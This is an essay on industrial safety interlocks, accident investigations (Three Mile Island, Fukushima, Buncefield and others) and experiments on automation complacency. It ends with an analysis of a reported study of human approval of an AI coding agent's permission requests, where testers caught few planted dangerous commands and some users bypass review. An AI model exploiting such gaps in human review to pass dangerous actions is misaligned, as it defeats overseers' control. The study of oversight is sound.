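Buncefield's supervisors were supposed to control each delivery by watching the fuel level, but they had come to rely routinely on the alarms, which were meant as a backup. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, each of the eight supervisors used the alarms in his own way. Sometimes they let the fuel rise past the "high" alarm, and when storage space was short they occasionally let it pass the "high-high" alarm, the last one before the automatic shutdown. The written procedures did not say when this was acceptable or what extra precautions it required.

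There were understandable reasons for the habit. The amount of fuel passing through the site had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and supervisors worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks and had little control over two of the three pipelines. One supervisor asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. The gauge kept sticking and the switch was often disabled, and each fault made staff more dependent on the other device, but management never considered the two problems together.

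This kind of reliance makes an interlock less protective, even if its hardware is unchanged, because it increases the number of demands on it. The gauge was sticking at a rate of about 50 times a year. Suppose one in ten of these failures would cause an overfill unless the switch acted. The switch would then face five demands a year instead of the 0.1 assumed in the earlier example. With the same failure rate and a perfect yearly test, the formula for frequent demands gives one overflow in about 71 years, compared with one in about 1,100 years at the earlier demand rate. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it.

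The Therac-20's fuses and breakers were a last defence, but at Chicago they regularly tripped because of a fault in the program. Staff could continue treating patients after each interruption, so the protection was in effect part of normal operation. The frequent trips should have been a warning that, although the interlocks were working, something else was failing often enough to need them.

The Metro's automatic system was designed to use the same track circuits to drive the trains, space them out in the rush hour and prevent collisions, with the driver as the backup. The NTSB thought the driver of the second train had probably come to trust a system that had stopped her safely many times, an effect researchers have also studied in laboratories. But her trust doesn't fully explain the collision, since she did apply the emergency brake but saw the other train too late. In the earlier incident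 at Rosslyn, the driver had stopped in time, with 20 feet to spare.

Salem does not fit this pattern, because the operators used the manual switch as intended, as a backup. Their mistake was to look no further once the shutdown had succeeded.

### What accident investigations cannot count

These four cases show how interlocks can fail without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens. Investigators seldom write long reports about a shutdown in which both breakers opened or a tank that stopped filling at the right level, and nobody counted the successful trips. At the meeting on NUREG-1000, Kerr similarly complained that he saw no convincing evaluation of how reliable existing reactor trip systems were. Two failures in four days at Salem were not enough to provide one, so the later Westinghouse estimate had to rely on component data.

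Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The faulty section at Fort Totten had been flickering on and off for 18 months. For most of that time it was showing trains that did not exist, which is a safe error, and the NTSB found no evidence that it was missing real trains immediately before the component was replaced. Shutting down every flickering circuit would have caught this fault, but it would also have stopped many trains for harmless ones. An accident report can show that there was a warning, but judging how useful it was also requires a count of false alarms.

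Metro's tests show how much selection can distort an estimate. After the collision, engineers first tested 96 track circuits, concentrating on those with suspicious records and others in the same equipment rooms. They found the type of oscillation seen at Fort Totten in 20 (21%). A wider programme then tested 1,482 circuits across the system and found it in 82 (5.5%). Metro judged the false signal strong enough to need correction in only eight. The first sample overstated how common the oscillation was by a factor of nearly four, even though engineers had chosen circuits on suspicion rather than because they had already caused a disaster.

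## Accidents in which operators could not see the plant's real state

At Salem and Buncefield, automatic protection failed and people did not notice. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the reactor was losing water and an emergency cooling system started automatically. The system worked, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they turned the cooling down, and part of the core melted.

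### Three Mile Island: the valve that stuck open

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid by holding it at high pressure. The cooling circuit is connected to a tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it. A relief valve on top of the tank opens when the pressure gets too high. If that valve sticks open, operators can shut a block valve in the same line.

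According to *Root causes of the Three Mile Island accident* (Rosztoczy, 2019), the accident began when operators cleaning part of the feedwater system accidentally tripped the pumps that supplied the steam generators. Emergency pumps started, but a maintenance error had left two valves closed, so their water did not reach the steam generators. *Observability-in-Depth* (Favarò and Saleh, 2014) notes that the control room had position indicators for those two valves, but tags covered them. The coolant heated up, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened. The reactor shut down automatically and the pressure fell. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open.

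At Three Mile Island, an indicator light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the light showed only that the valve's controls had sent the signal to close. Nothing in the room directly showed the valve's position.

High-pressure injection, the emergency system that pumps water into the reactor, came on automatically. The operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rise and feared that the whole circuit was filling with water, which would have left no steam cushion to absorb changes in pressure. They cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The injection was off or too weak for long periods that morning, and much of the core was above the water. The commission concluded that if the operators had not reduced the flow,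 the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The operators closed the block valve two hours and 20 minutes into the accident.

### A correct reading of the wrong quantity

The reactor had no gauge for the depth of water over the core, so the operators relied on the pressuriser level, as they had been trained to. This is usually a good substitute, because the rest of the circuit is full of liquid and any gain or loss of coolant changes the level in the pressuriser. But the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam replaced water elsewhere in the circuit. A bend in the connecting pipe, which the designers had added to keep steam out of the pressuriser, helped to hold water in it. Rosztoczy explains that the water could therefore fall below the top of the core while the pressuriser level remained high.

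Accounts differ on whether the level gauge was also faulty. Lochbaum (2016), in *Command and Control*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that it gave a falsely high reading. Physics Today reported that the reading was probably correct, despite early conjectures to the contrary. Rosztoczy's explanation supports the second view because it does not require a faulty gauge. If the reading was correct, a more accurate level gauge in the same place would have made no difference.

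Physics Today argued that the operators should have recognised the leak from the falling pressure and constant coolant temperature. Water boils at about 650°F under 2,200 pounds per square inch, but at about 545°F under 1,000. Coolant that stays at 580°F therefore starts to boil once the pressure drops to about 1,300. By comparing the two readings with a table of boiling points, the operators could have worked out that the circuit no longer held only liquid and that the pressuriser level no longer showed how much water was left.

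Rosztoczy lists several other signs of the leak.

| What the operators could observe | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| High temperature in the relief valve's drain pipe | Hot coolant was passing through the valve |
| An alarm for high water in the containment building's sump | The escaped coolant was collecting there |
| Rising temperature and pressure in the containment building | Steam was escaping into it |
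| Vibrating coolant pumps | They were pumping steam mixed with water |
| High neutron readings | Less water stood between the core and the detectors |

Any of these could have led the operators to the stuck valve, and they then only had to close the block valve. But they had many other signals to deal with. The Kemeny Commission found that over 100 alarms went off in the early stages and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and other instruments went off their scales. The commission accepted that the operators could have prevented the damage by leaving the injection on, but it did not regard "operator error" as the fundamental cause.

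The accident doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about interlocks. A light showing the valve's true position or a gauge for the water over the core would probably have helped. But the core would also have survived if nobody had been able to turn the injection down. The automatic system acted on falling pressure, which was a better indicator of this leak than the pressuriser level the operators relied on.

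The containment building, which is supposed to seal automatically to keep radioactive material inside, did not do so for nearly four hours, Physics Today reported. The controls were set to seal it only when pressure inside was high, and the leak through the relief valve raised that pressure slowly.

### Davis-Besse in 1977 and other warnings

A very similar event had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). On 24 September 1977 the plant lost feedwater to a steam generator, and the relief valve opened and failed to close. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the high-pressure injection, as the operators at Three Mile Island later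 did. But the reactor was at only 9% power, and the Davis-Besse operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences.

The Kemeny Commission found that B&W and the NRC both investigated the event, but neither told other plants how their operators should respond to one like it. A B&W engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could quite possibly have uncovered the core. A rule proposed within B&W would have allowed operators to stop the injection only after the pressure had recovered or once another injection system was supplying enough water, and no longer because of the pressuriser level alone. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility also identified the danger more than a year before the accident, but their warnings did not reach the plants either.

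The relief valve at Three Mile Island had stuck open about a year before the accident, and the plant installed the indicator light in response. The plant was right to monitor the valve, but the light would show "closed" even when the valve was stuck open. The Kemeny Commission considered that the light contributed to the confusion during the accident.

According to Rosztoczy, relief valves had failed to close seven times at B&W plants before the accident. He attributes the failure to learn from these events to a gap in the safety analysis. Analysts had calculated the effects of coolant leaks through progressively smaller holes and found that the consequences became milder as the holes shrank. They stopped at about 0.1 square feet because the calculations were expensive and the trend seemed clear. The relief valve's opening was about 2 square inches, roughly a seventh of that size. Analysis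 after the accident found that the trend reverses for very small holes, and that a leak from the top of the pressuriser behaves differently again. Since nobody had calculated this case, neither the operators' training nor the simulator included it. The plant had an emergency procedure for a relief valve that stuck open, but the Kemeny Commission found that it left out the fact that operators would have a loss-of-coolant accident unless they closed the block valve.

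Other American designers of pressurised-water reactors had left out the same analysis. This lends some support to the NRC staff, who in the later dispute over neutron monitors distrusted using a list of anticipated events to decide what operators need to see.

### Fukushima Daiichi 1: one cause, no cooling and no lamps

The operators at Three Mile Island had too many readings, while those at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had almost none on 11 March 2011. An earthquake shut the reactor down, and the tsunami that followed flooded the electrical equipment, including the batteries that powered the control room's instruments.

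Unit 1 had an emergency cooling system called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor rose into tubes inside a water tank outside the containment vessel, condensed there and ran back to the reactor by gravity. The system needed no pumps, but its valves had to be open. It had two loops, each with two motor-driven valves inside the containment vessel and two outside. The inner valves ran on alternating current and the outer ones on direct current from the batteries.

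A break in one of these pipes could have released reactor steam outside the containment vessel, so a protective circuit closed all four valves in a loop if it detected a break. The designers had made this circuit fail-safe, so it gave the same signal if it lost power. However, the valve motors also needed power. A valve would close fully or partly if the circuit lost power before the motor did, and would stay where it was if the motor lost power first.

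The condenser had started automatically after the earthquake. The operators stopped it about ten minutes later because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed. They then controlled the pressure with one loop by opening and closing its outer valve. That valve was closed when the tsunami arrived. When the batteries failed, the position lamps went out, so the operators could not tell whether any of the valves were open.

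At 18:18 some of the lamps came back on and showed that two outer valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam coming from the condenser's vent, but only briefly. Seven minutes later they closed one of the valves again, partly because they feared that the tank had run dry. They still had no indication for the inner valves. The tank was still about 65% full when the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), inspected it that October. Managers at the site's emergency centre had continued to believe for hours that the condenser was cooling the reactor. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded in its interim report of December 2011 that the condenser had lost almost all its function when the tsunami struck.

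At 21:19, staff used temporary batteries to get a reading of the reactor's water level, which showed the water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. TEPCO's later calculations indicate that the water had dropped below the top of the fuel about three hours earlier. The gauge compared the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a separate reference column. Heat from the accident had probably boiled away part of that column, which made the gauge read too high.

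The valves' "fail-safe" position was closed, which was safe if a pipe had broken but dangerous if the reactor was overheating. No fixed position was safe in both cases, so someone had to know which problem the plant had. Losing the batteries could both close the valves and remove the means of discovering that they had closed, making it a common cause of failure for cooling and monitoring.

If people had known that the condenser had stopped, they would have had reason to look several hours sooner for another way to cool the reactor. Good indications alone would not have restored the condenser's cooling, because its inner valves could not move without alternating current.

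### Chain reactions during shutdown work

On 7 November 1973, staff at Vermont Yankee, a boiling-water reactor plant, unintentionally disabled its one-rod-out interlock. They had loaded the core and wanted to check the position of the fuel with a television camera mounted on the refuelling hoist while testing how freely the control rods moved. The refuelling interlocks prevented the hoist from travelling over the core with a rod withdrawn, so technicians installed jumpers, temporary wires that bypass part of a circuit.

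The jumpers bypassed more than anyone had planned. According to the plant owner's report of 14 November, held in NRC records, they also removed the protection against withdrawing a second rod. Staff did not record the jumpers in the general plant log, and the operators did not know enough about which interlock functions were disabled. During the tests, somebody left one rod fully withdrawn. After the camera work ended, the operator began withdrawing the rod next to that one.

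These rods move through numbered positions, from 0 when fully in to 48 when fully out. A later test found that the core became critical when the second rod reached 16. When the rod was somewhere between 20 and 26, the operator noticed a rapid response on the source range monitors and started to put it back in. At that moment, the readings on another set of neutron monitors reached their limit, which triggered the automatic insertion of all the rods. The fuel was undamaged, but the lid was off the reactor vessel and five people were on the refuelling floor.

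The position display for the forgotten rod worked throughout but did not prevent the mistake, and the operator could not explain why he had missed it. Staff had bypassed the interlock. The event ended because both a person and an automatic trip responded to the neutron level. The trip did not depend on the rod positions or on the circuits with the jumpers, so the same error could not disable it.

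NRC's *Inadvertent Criticality in a Boiling Water Reactor* (1973) reports that staff had also bypassed the rod worth minimiser, which restricts the order in which operators can move rods. The agency's predecessor sent this bulletin to other plants, asking them to check that their procedures required tests of the relevant interlocks before any control rod testing, and that each shift told the next about the condition of all safety equipment.

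A much longer event occurred at the Shika 1 reactor in Japan on 18 June 1999, while staff were preparing to test the reactor's shutdown function. According to CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that follows nuclear safety, the owner, Hokuriku Electric, presumed that an incorrect valve adjustment had caused three control rods to drop out of position. Japan Press reported that the reactor had 89 rods. The core went critical for about 15 minutes, again with the vessel's lid off.

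The automatic shutdown failed at Shika, and staff had to reinsert the rods manually. Oneindia's *Japan utility covers up 1999 nuclear criticality* (2007) reported this when the company admitted the event almost eight years later. The plant's manager had decided not to tell the government. World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* reports that Hokuriku Electric later said its calculations showed that the power had spiked but would not have damaged the fuel. Those calculations are a reconstruction, because the plant kept no records of the event.

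An older event came to light in the same month. World Nuclear News' *Tepco reveals series of past incidents* (2007) described how five rods had slipped at Fukushima Daiichi 3 in 1978, probably causing a criticality that could have lasted up to seven and a half hours. Two more Japanese utilities admitted that rods had slipped during inspections at their plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Reactions to Shika 1 criticality*, Japanese officials thought that sharing such experience could have prevented the event at Shika. Similarly, people at Davis-Besse had seen the problem before the accident at Three Mile Island, but people at Three Mile Island had not heard about it.

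Measurement also remains necessary after a successful shutdown. NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-39* describes unplanned returns to criticality at three American plants, Monticello, Big Rock Point and Grand Gulf. In each case, the reactor's water cooled while operators were shutting the reactor down, and this restarted the chain reaction.

### How layers of defence can hide a problem

Nuclear plants rely on "defence in depth", a series of barriers meant to ensure that no single failure causes an accident. Favarò and Saleh argue that these barriers can also prevent people from noticing that the plant is becoming more dangerous. They describe two ways this happens.

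A physical barrier between people and a hazard can hide the hazard from them. In underground coal mines, workers seal off finished sections. Ventilation stops there, and methane can build up unnoticed to an explosive concentration of between 5% and 15%. Twelve miners died after methane exploded in a sealed section of the Sago mine in West Virginia in January 2006.

A successful defence also hides the fault it guards against, because stopping a local fault from affecting the plant's output removes the symptom that would have alerted people to it. At Salem, the manual shutdown concealed the failure of the automatic one, and the Therac-20's fuses concealed a software error.

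Favarò and Saleh's remedy is "observability-in-depth", under which designers match each barrier with some means of monitoring its condition. They write H(t) for the actual level of hazard at time t and Ĥ(t) for the level that the operators believe they face. The gap is

ΔH = |H(t) − Ĥ(t)|

Monitoring should generally keep this gap small, and should close it completely whenever the plant reaches a level that one of the barriers was supposed to prevent. *Towards the development of the Observability-in-Depth Safety Principle for the Nuclear Industry*, a shorter conference paper by Favarò and Saleh, adds that no barrier should conceal the breach of another.

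A dormant fault has no effect on the system's outputs, so observability in the control theorists' sense is not enough to detect it, and somebody has to inspect the barrier directly. At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the coolant. The workers found the cavity partly by luck, because a nozzle they were repairing tipped over.

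A simple calculation shows how much monitoring barriers can matter. Suppose two barriers each break at random about once in ten years, and an accident occurs when both are broken. If nobody notices the first break, the average wait for an accident is 15 years, because it takes five years on average for one barrier to break and another ten for the other. With a single barrier the average wait would be ten years, so the second barrier adds only five. Now suppose people notice every break at once and take a week on average to repair it. The other barrier then has only about one chance in 520 of breaking before the repair is finished, and the average wait for an accident rises to about 2,600 years.

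The benefit depends heavily on how reliably the monitor detects breaks. If it misses one in ten, and nothing else reveals those breaks, the average wait is about 60 years. That is four times as long as with no monitoring, but a small fraction of the wait with perfect monitoring.

Favarò and Saleh believe that their principle would have ended the accident at Three Mile Island before the core melted. They use this to argue against the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called the accident "normal", meaning that such events are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex and tightly linked ways. Their objection is reasonable, since a position sensor on the relief valve and a gauge for the water over the core required only ordinary engineering. But the operators might not have acted correctly on two more readings amid 100 alarms, since they had already discounted several that pointed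 to a leak.

They cite about 90 cases of unmonitored release paths and more than 1,400 of lost containment in the NRC's database of event reports. These figures come from keyword searches, so they count the reports that contain certain words. They do not show how many of the events better monitoring would have prevented, or how often the existing monitors misled someone.

### When the monitoring misleads

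Lochbaum describes three later events at American plants in which people drew the wrong conclusion from their instruments. At the Perry plant in Ohio in June 1986, workers were warming beds of charcoal for a test when two temperature readings quickly rose to 250°F, the top of their scale. A technician connected an instrument with a wider range and got readings of over 1,000°F. There was also smoke. The staff concluded that the sensors had failed and that the insulation on their wires was smouldering. The next morning, they measured 254°F on the outside of the charcoal's vault and realised that the charcoal was on fire.

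At Seabrook in New Hampshire in November 2012, two gauges for the water level in a cooling tower basin differed by about a foot, and only the higher reading met the operating licence's requirement. The operators assumed that the lower reading was wrong. Five weeks later, workers established that the higher reading was wrong, and the operators added water.

The third event, at Millstone in Connecticut in October 2015, resembles Three Mile Island. A relief valve opened in the cooling system of a reactor that was already shut down, and more than 80 gallons of coolant a minute flowed into a drain tank. The operators saw the level in the pressuriser fall, but thought the water was shrinking as it cooled. They thought to check the drain tank, but its gauge read minus 9%. The tank had been about half full before the leak, but the incoming coolant had raised the pressure inside it from about 20 to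 over 260 pounds per square inch, which pushed down the gauge's float. The operators took about three hours to recognise the leak and less than ten minutes more to stop it. By then the reactor had lost about 16,570 gallons.

At Perry and Seabrook, people rejected a correct reading. Better instruments would have helped less than a rule for handling alarming or conflicting readings. At Seabrook, the gauges disagreed, so at least one was wrong, and somebody could have measured the water another way that same day.

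At Millstone, by contrast, the leak itself made the gauge read low. Similarly, heat probably made the water-level gauge at Fukushima read high, and an intense beam made the Therac-25's radiation detectors read low. Because accident conditions cause these errors, tests under normal conditions would not expose them, and a gauge may be more likely to mislead during an accident than its ordinary failure record suggests. At Millstone, a second gauge of the same kind in the same tank would probably have given the same wrong reading, but a measurement based on something else, such as tank pressure, could have revealed the leak.

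Lochbaum advises taking every sign of a possible problem seriously until careful work has shown it to be false. Automatic protection already does this in a crude way. In 2015, faulty signals shut down healthy reactors at Waterford in Louisiana and Hope Creek in New Jersey, and some electricity generation was lost. The policy is easy to follow if one action is safe whether the reading is true or false, as shutting down usually is. It would not have been enough at Three Mile Island, where the operators cut the water injection because they were taking a warning seriously. A full pressuriser was a recognised danger that required less water, but the falling pressure required more. To choose correctly, the operators needed to know how much water was over the core.

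## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

In an experiment, researchers can measure how often operators catch a fault in time, because they plant the faults and can count both the catches and the misses. Accident reports cannot provide this rate, which is needed to judge whether a person watching a gauge is a real alternative to an interlock. The failure rate in the earlier tank example, one unstopped overfill in ten for an operator with a working gauge, was only an assumption.

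### Watching while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the experiment measured how well the participants noticed the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

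After about 20 minutes, people whose automatic routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Researchers call this "automation complacency", meaning that people check an automatic system less than they should. But when participants only had to monitor the routine, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

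People can therefore be good monitors, at least for half an hour, if monitoring is their only job. Most control room operators have other duties, as Buncefield's did. Removing those duties may not be enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, reports that researchers have also found excessive reliance on automation in people with only one task, possibly in part because the machine's output is hard to check.

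### Events that an aid does not announce

Skitka compared people who had an automatic aid with people who did not in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

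| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though the gauges or map contradicted them. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the same percentages for the 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Psychologists call failing to notice an unannounced event an "omission error" and following a wrong instruction a "commission error". Both are forms of "automation bias".

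The aid raised the total number of correct responses by about five in 100, but the students were a poor backup for it. They missed 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, nearly 14 times the 0.18 they would have missed if they had watched the gauges as closely as the students without an aid. If those six events were typical, students without an aid would have missed about three events in 100. Students with the aid missed at least 2.44 in 100, so they were hardly better at noticing events. The aid improved results by getting people to press the correct button.

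The students with the aid underestimated its reliability but still failed to check the gauges. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both types.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Almost all of the pilots shut down the engine, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

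Skitka's percentages can be applied to the tank example, where the high-level switch fails on 0.0088 of demands. If the operator missed 3% of the overfills that the switch failed to stop, both layers would fail on 0.00026 of demands. At 41%, they would fail on 0.0036. Students using a joystick differ from fuel supervisors, so neither number predicts the failure rate at a real site. But the calculation shows that an operator's value as a backup depends on how they work when the interlock is present. Measuring their skill without it could make the estimated failure rate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

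The comparison with a tank is also imperfect because Skitka's aid prompted the students about nearly everything, whereas a high-level switch is silent for years and may do less to change how people watch. The gauge alarms at Buncefield are a closer match to the aid because supervisors came to rely on them during ordinary deliveries.

### A second person

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether adding another person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring, and the "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to do. Some crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

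On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. Neither a second person nor the prompt to verify changed this rate significantly. If one person misses 31% of events and a partner independently misses the same share, the pair should miss only about 10%. Given the spread in the results and 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected a drop that large.

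Two people using the same aid are therefore a bit like two safety channels with a common cause of failure. Both can stop looking because the aid gives no alert. Skitka also mentions "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group, as a possible explanation. Co-pilots might have helped more without arithmetic to do.

Crews that learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for crews with ordinary training. But this training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

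### Training with real failures

People may learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing that one is possible. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system ran by itself until something broke. Then an aid announced the fault, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

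In the group's first experiment, with 24 participants, the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had received false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Even so, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of people accepted a wrong diagnosis near the end.

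Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested what happens when the aid fails to announce a fault. During practice, the aid stayed silent on two of ten faults for one group and announced all ten for the other. The main session had 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and did not announce the tenth. Among people who had only heard a warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in practice. By the second silent failure, three faults later, the difference had almost disappeared, with 22% and 18% missing it, apparently because the first group had learned from the earlier failure.

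The lesson did not carry over to other failures. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the participants accepted the diagnosis, with little difference between the two groups. Conversely, in the earlier experiment, trainees who had experienced false diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. So trainers have to know which failures to rehearse. With 23 participants, the experiment can support a large difference like 80% against 18%, but it gives only rough estimates of the rates themselves.

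Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied a larger group of 88 engineering students in *Misuse of automation*. All had passed a test of diagnosing faults without help and had been warned to cross-check the aid. Two of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail accepted a later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right five times or 20 times before the wrong diagnosis made no significant difference.

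Of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at everything they needed to. The other five had opened every relevant reading, but four of them seemed to have taken in little of what they saw, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". A site's records could show that an operator opened the right display, and that the display was correct, without showing that the operator understood it.

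These experiments suggest that proof tests could give operators practice at noticing a silent alarm, as well as find broken hardware. A test could occasionally keep the tank's alarm silent while someone safely simulates a high level. The test would have to be unexpected, since people who know that one is under way will watch the gauge. None of these experiments followed people for years, so it is unclear how often operators would need this practice.

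### How well the findings hold up

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency and automation bias in both beginners and experts. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because experience of failures reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

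The size of the effect varies widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a meta-analysis, a study that combines earlier results, in which wrong advice from clinical decision aids made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, a clinician who would be wrong on 20% of cases without the aid would be wrong on about 25% with its bad advice. This effect is small compared with the difference between 3% and 41% in Skitka's experiment, though Skitka's figures are for cases where the aid was silent, not where it gave wrong advice.

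Participants' motives may explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all had experts do tasks from their own field, and evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

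Recent work also complicates the idea that trust makes people slow to respond. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested how well people took over from failed automation and did not reproduce an earlier finding that people responded more slowly when their trust rose. That finding is related to the three classic experiments, but the failure to replicate it does not affect their results.

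A gradual decline is harder to notice than a sudden failure. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalysed a 2026 experiment in which people looked for scratches on smartphone screens with an aid that quietly got worse, and estimated how much reliability the aid had to lose before people had a 50% chance of reporting a failure. The required loss became smaller the longer people monitored the aid, but it remained larger for an aid that started at 90% reliability than for the comparison aid. Someone who supervises an interlock by checking its results may therefore miss a substantial decline, even without becoming less attentive over time.

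### One dangerous command among many

Someone who supervises an AI agent often has a different job from the people in these experiments. The agent proposes a command, and the person approves or rejects it before it runs. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of this arrangement with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

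The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's permission gate blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the gate's rate stayed flat.

The decline looks like complacency, plausibly caused by repeated safe requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have reached 50 requests sooner, in which case part of the drop reflects which testers got that far. A better test would place the dangerous command at a random position and compare testers who work at similar speeds.

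In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that many approve by reflex. The percentage is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. The study is more informative because the correct answer was known in advance.

People reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans come up less often and concern how the work will be done, which users care about. But users can reject a plan because they dislike its design, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

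Some users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and that almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. An assessment of human review should include the sessions that bypass permission requests, because users who have turned off the requests don't block any actions.

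### What people and the gate both missed

Anthropic also reported that the gate blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the gate allowed. The remaining numbers can be found by subtraction.

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the gate missed. They caught 13.6% overall, so they would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been independent of the gate's. The testers and the gate tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some dangerous commands resemble ordinary ones.

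This calculation uses a small count. If the 116 cases are treated as independent trials, the 95% range for people's catch rate is roughly 2% to 11%. That range excludes 13.6%, but it is too narrow if the study used only a few different commands. In that case, the gate might have missed the same command many times, and the result would depend heavily on how dangerous that command looked to people.

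The overlap matters less in practice than the testers' low catch rate. If either the gate or the testers could block a command, the number of missed commands would fall from 116 with the gate alone to 110 with both. If their failures had been independent, the number would still have been about 100. Independence matters more in the beta-factor model, where both channels are fairly reliable. Here the testers fail 86% of the time, so they would catch few of the commands the gate misses even if their failures were independent.

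Even six extra catches may be too many to expect from a system that uses both a gate and a person. The testers decided without the gate's help. If they had known that a gate was also checking each command, they might have read even less carefully, as Skitka's students did with their gauges. But a gate that passed only a few doubtful commands to a person would spare that person dozens of routine requests. The study tested neither arrangement.

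### Reading a command and seeing its effect

Developers might well do better than 13.6% on their own projects. The testers had no stake in the files, much like the online workers in the survey of AI studies, and a developer who could lose a month's work has more reason to read carefully. But the testers also knew that they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which made the task easier. Anthropic, which collected the responses, was not a neutral party, since it published the results to explain why it was making the gate its default. An outside group would have to repeat the study before anyone could treat 13.6% as a typical rate.

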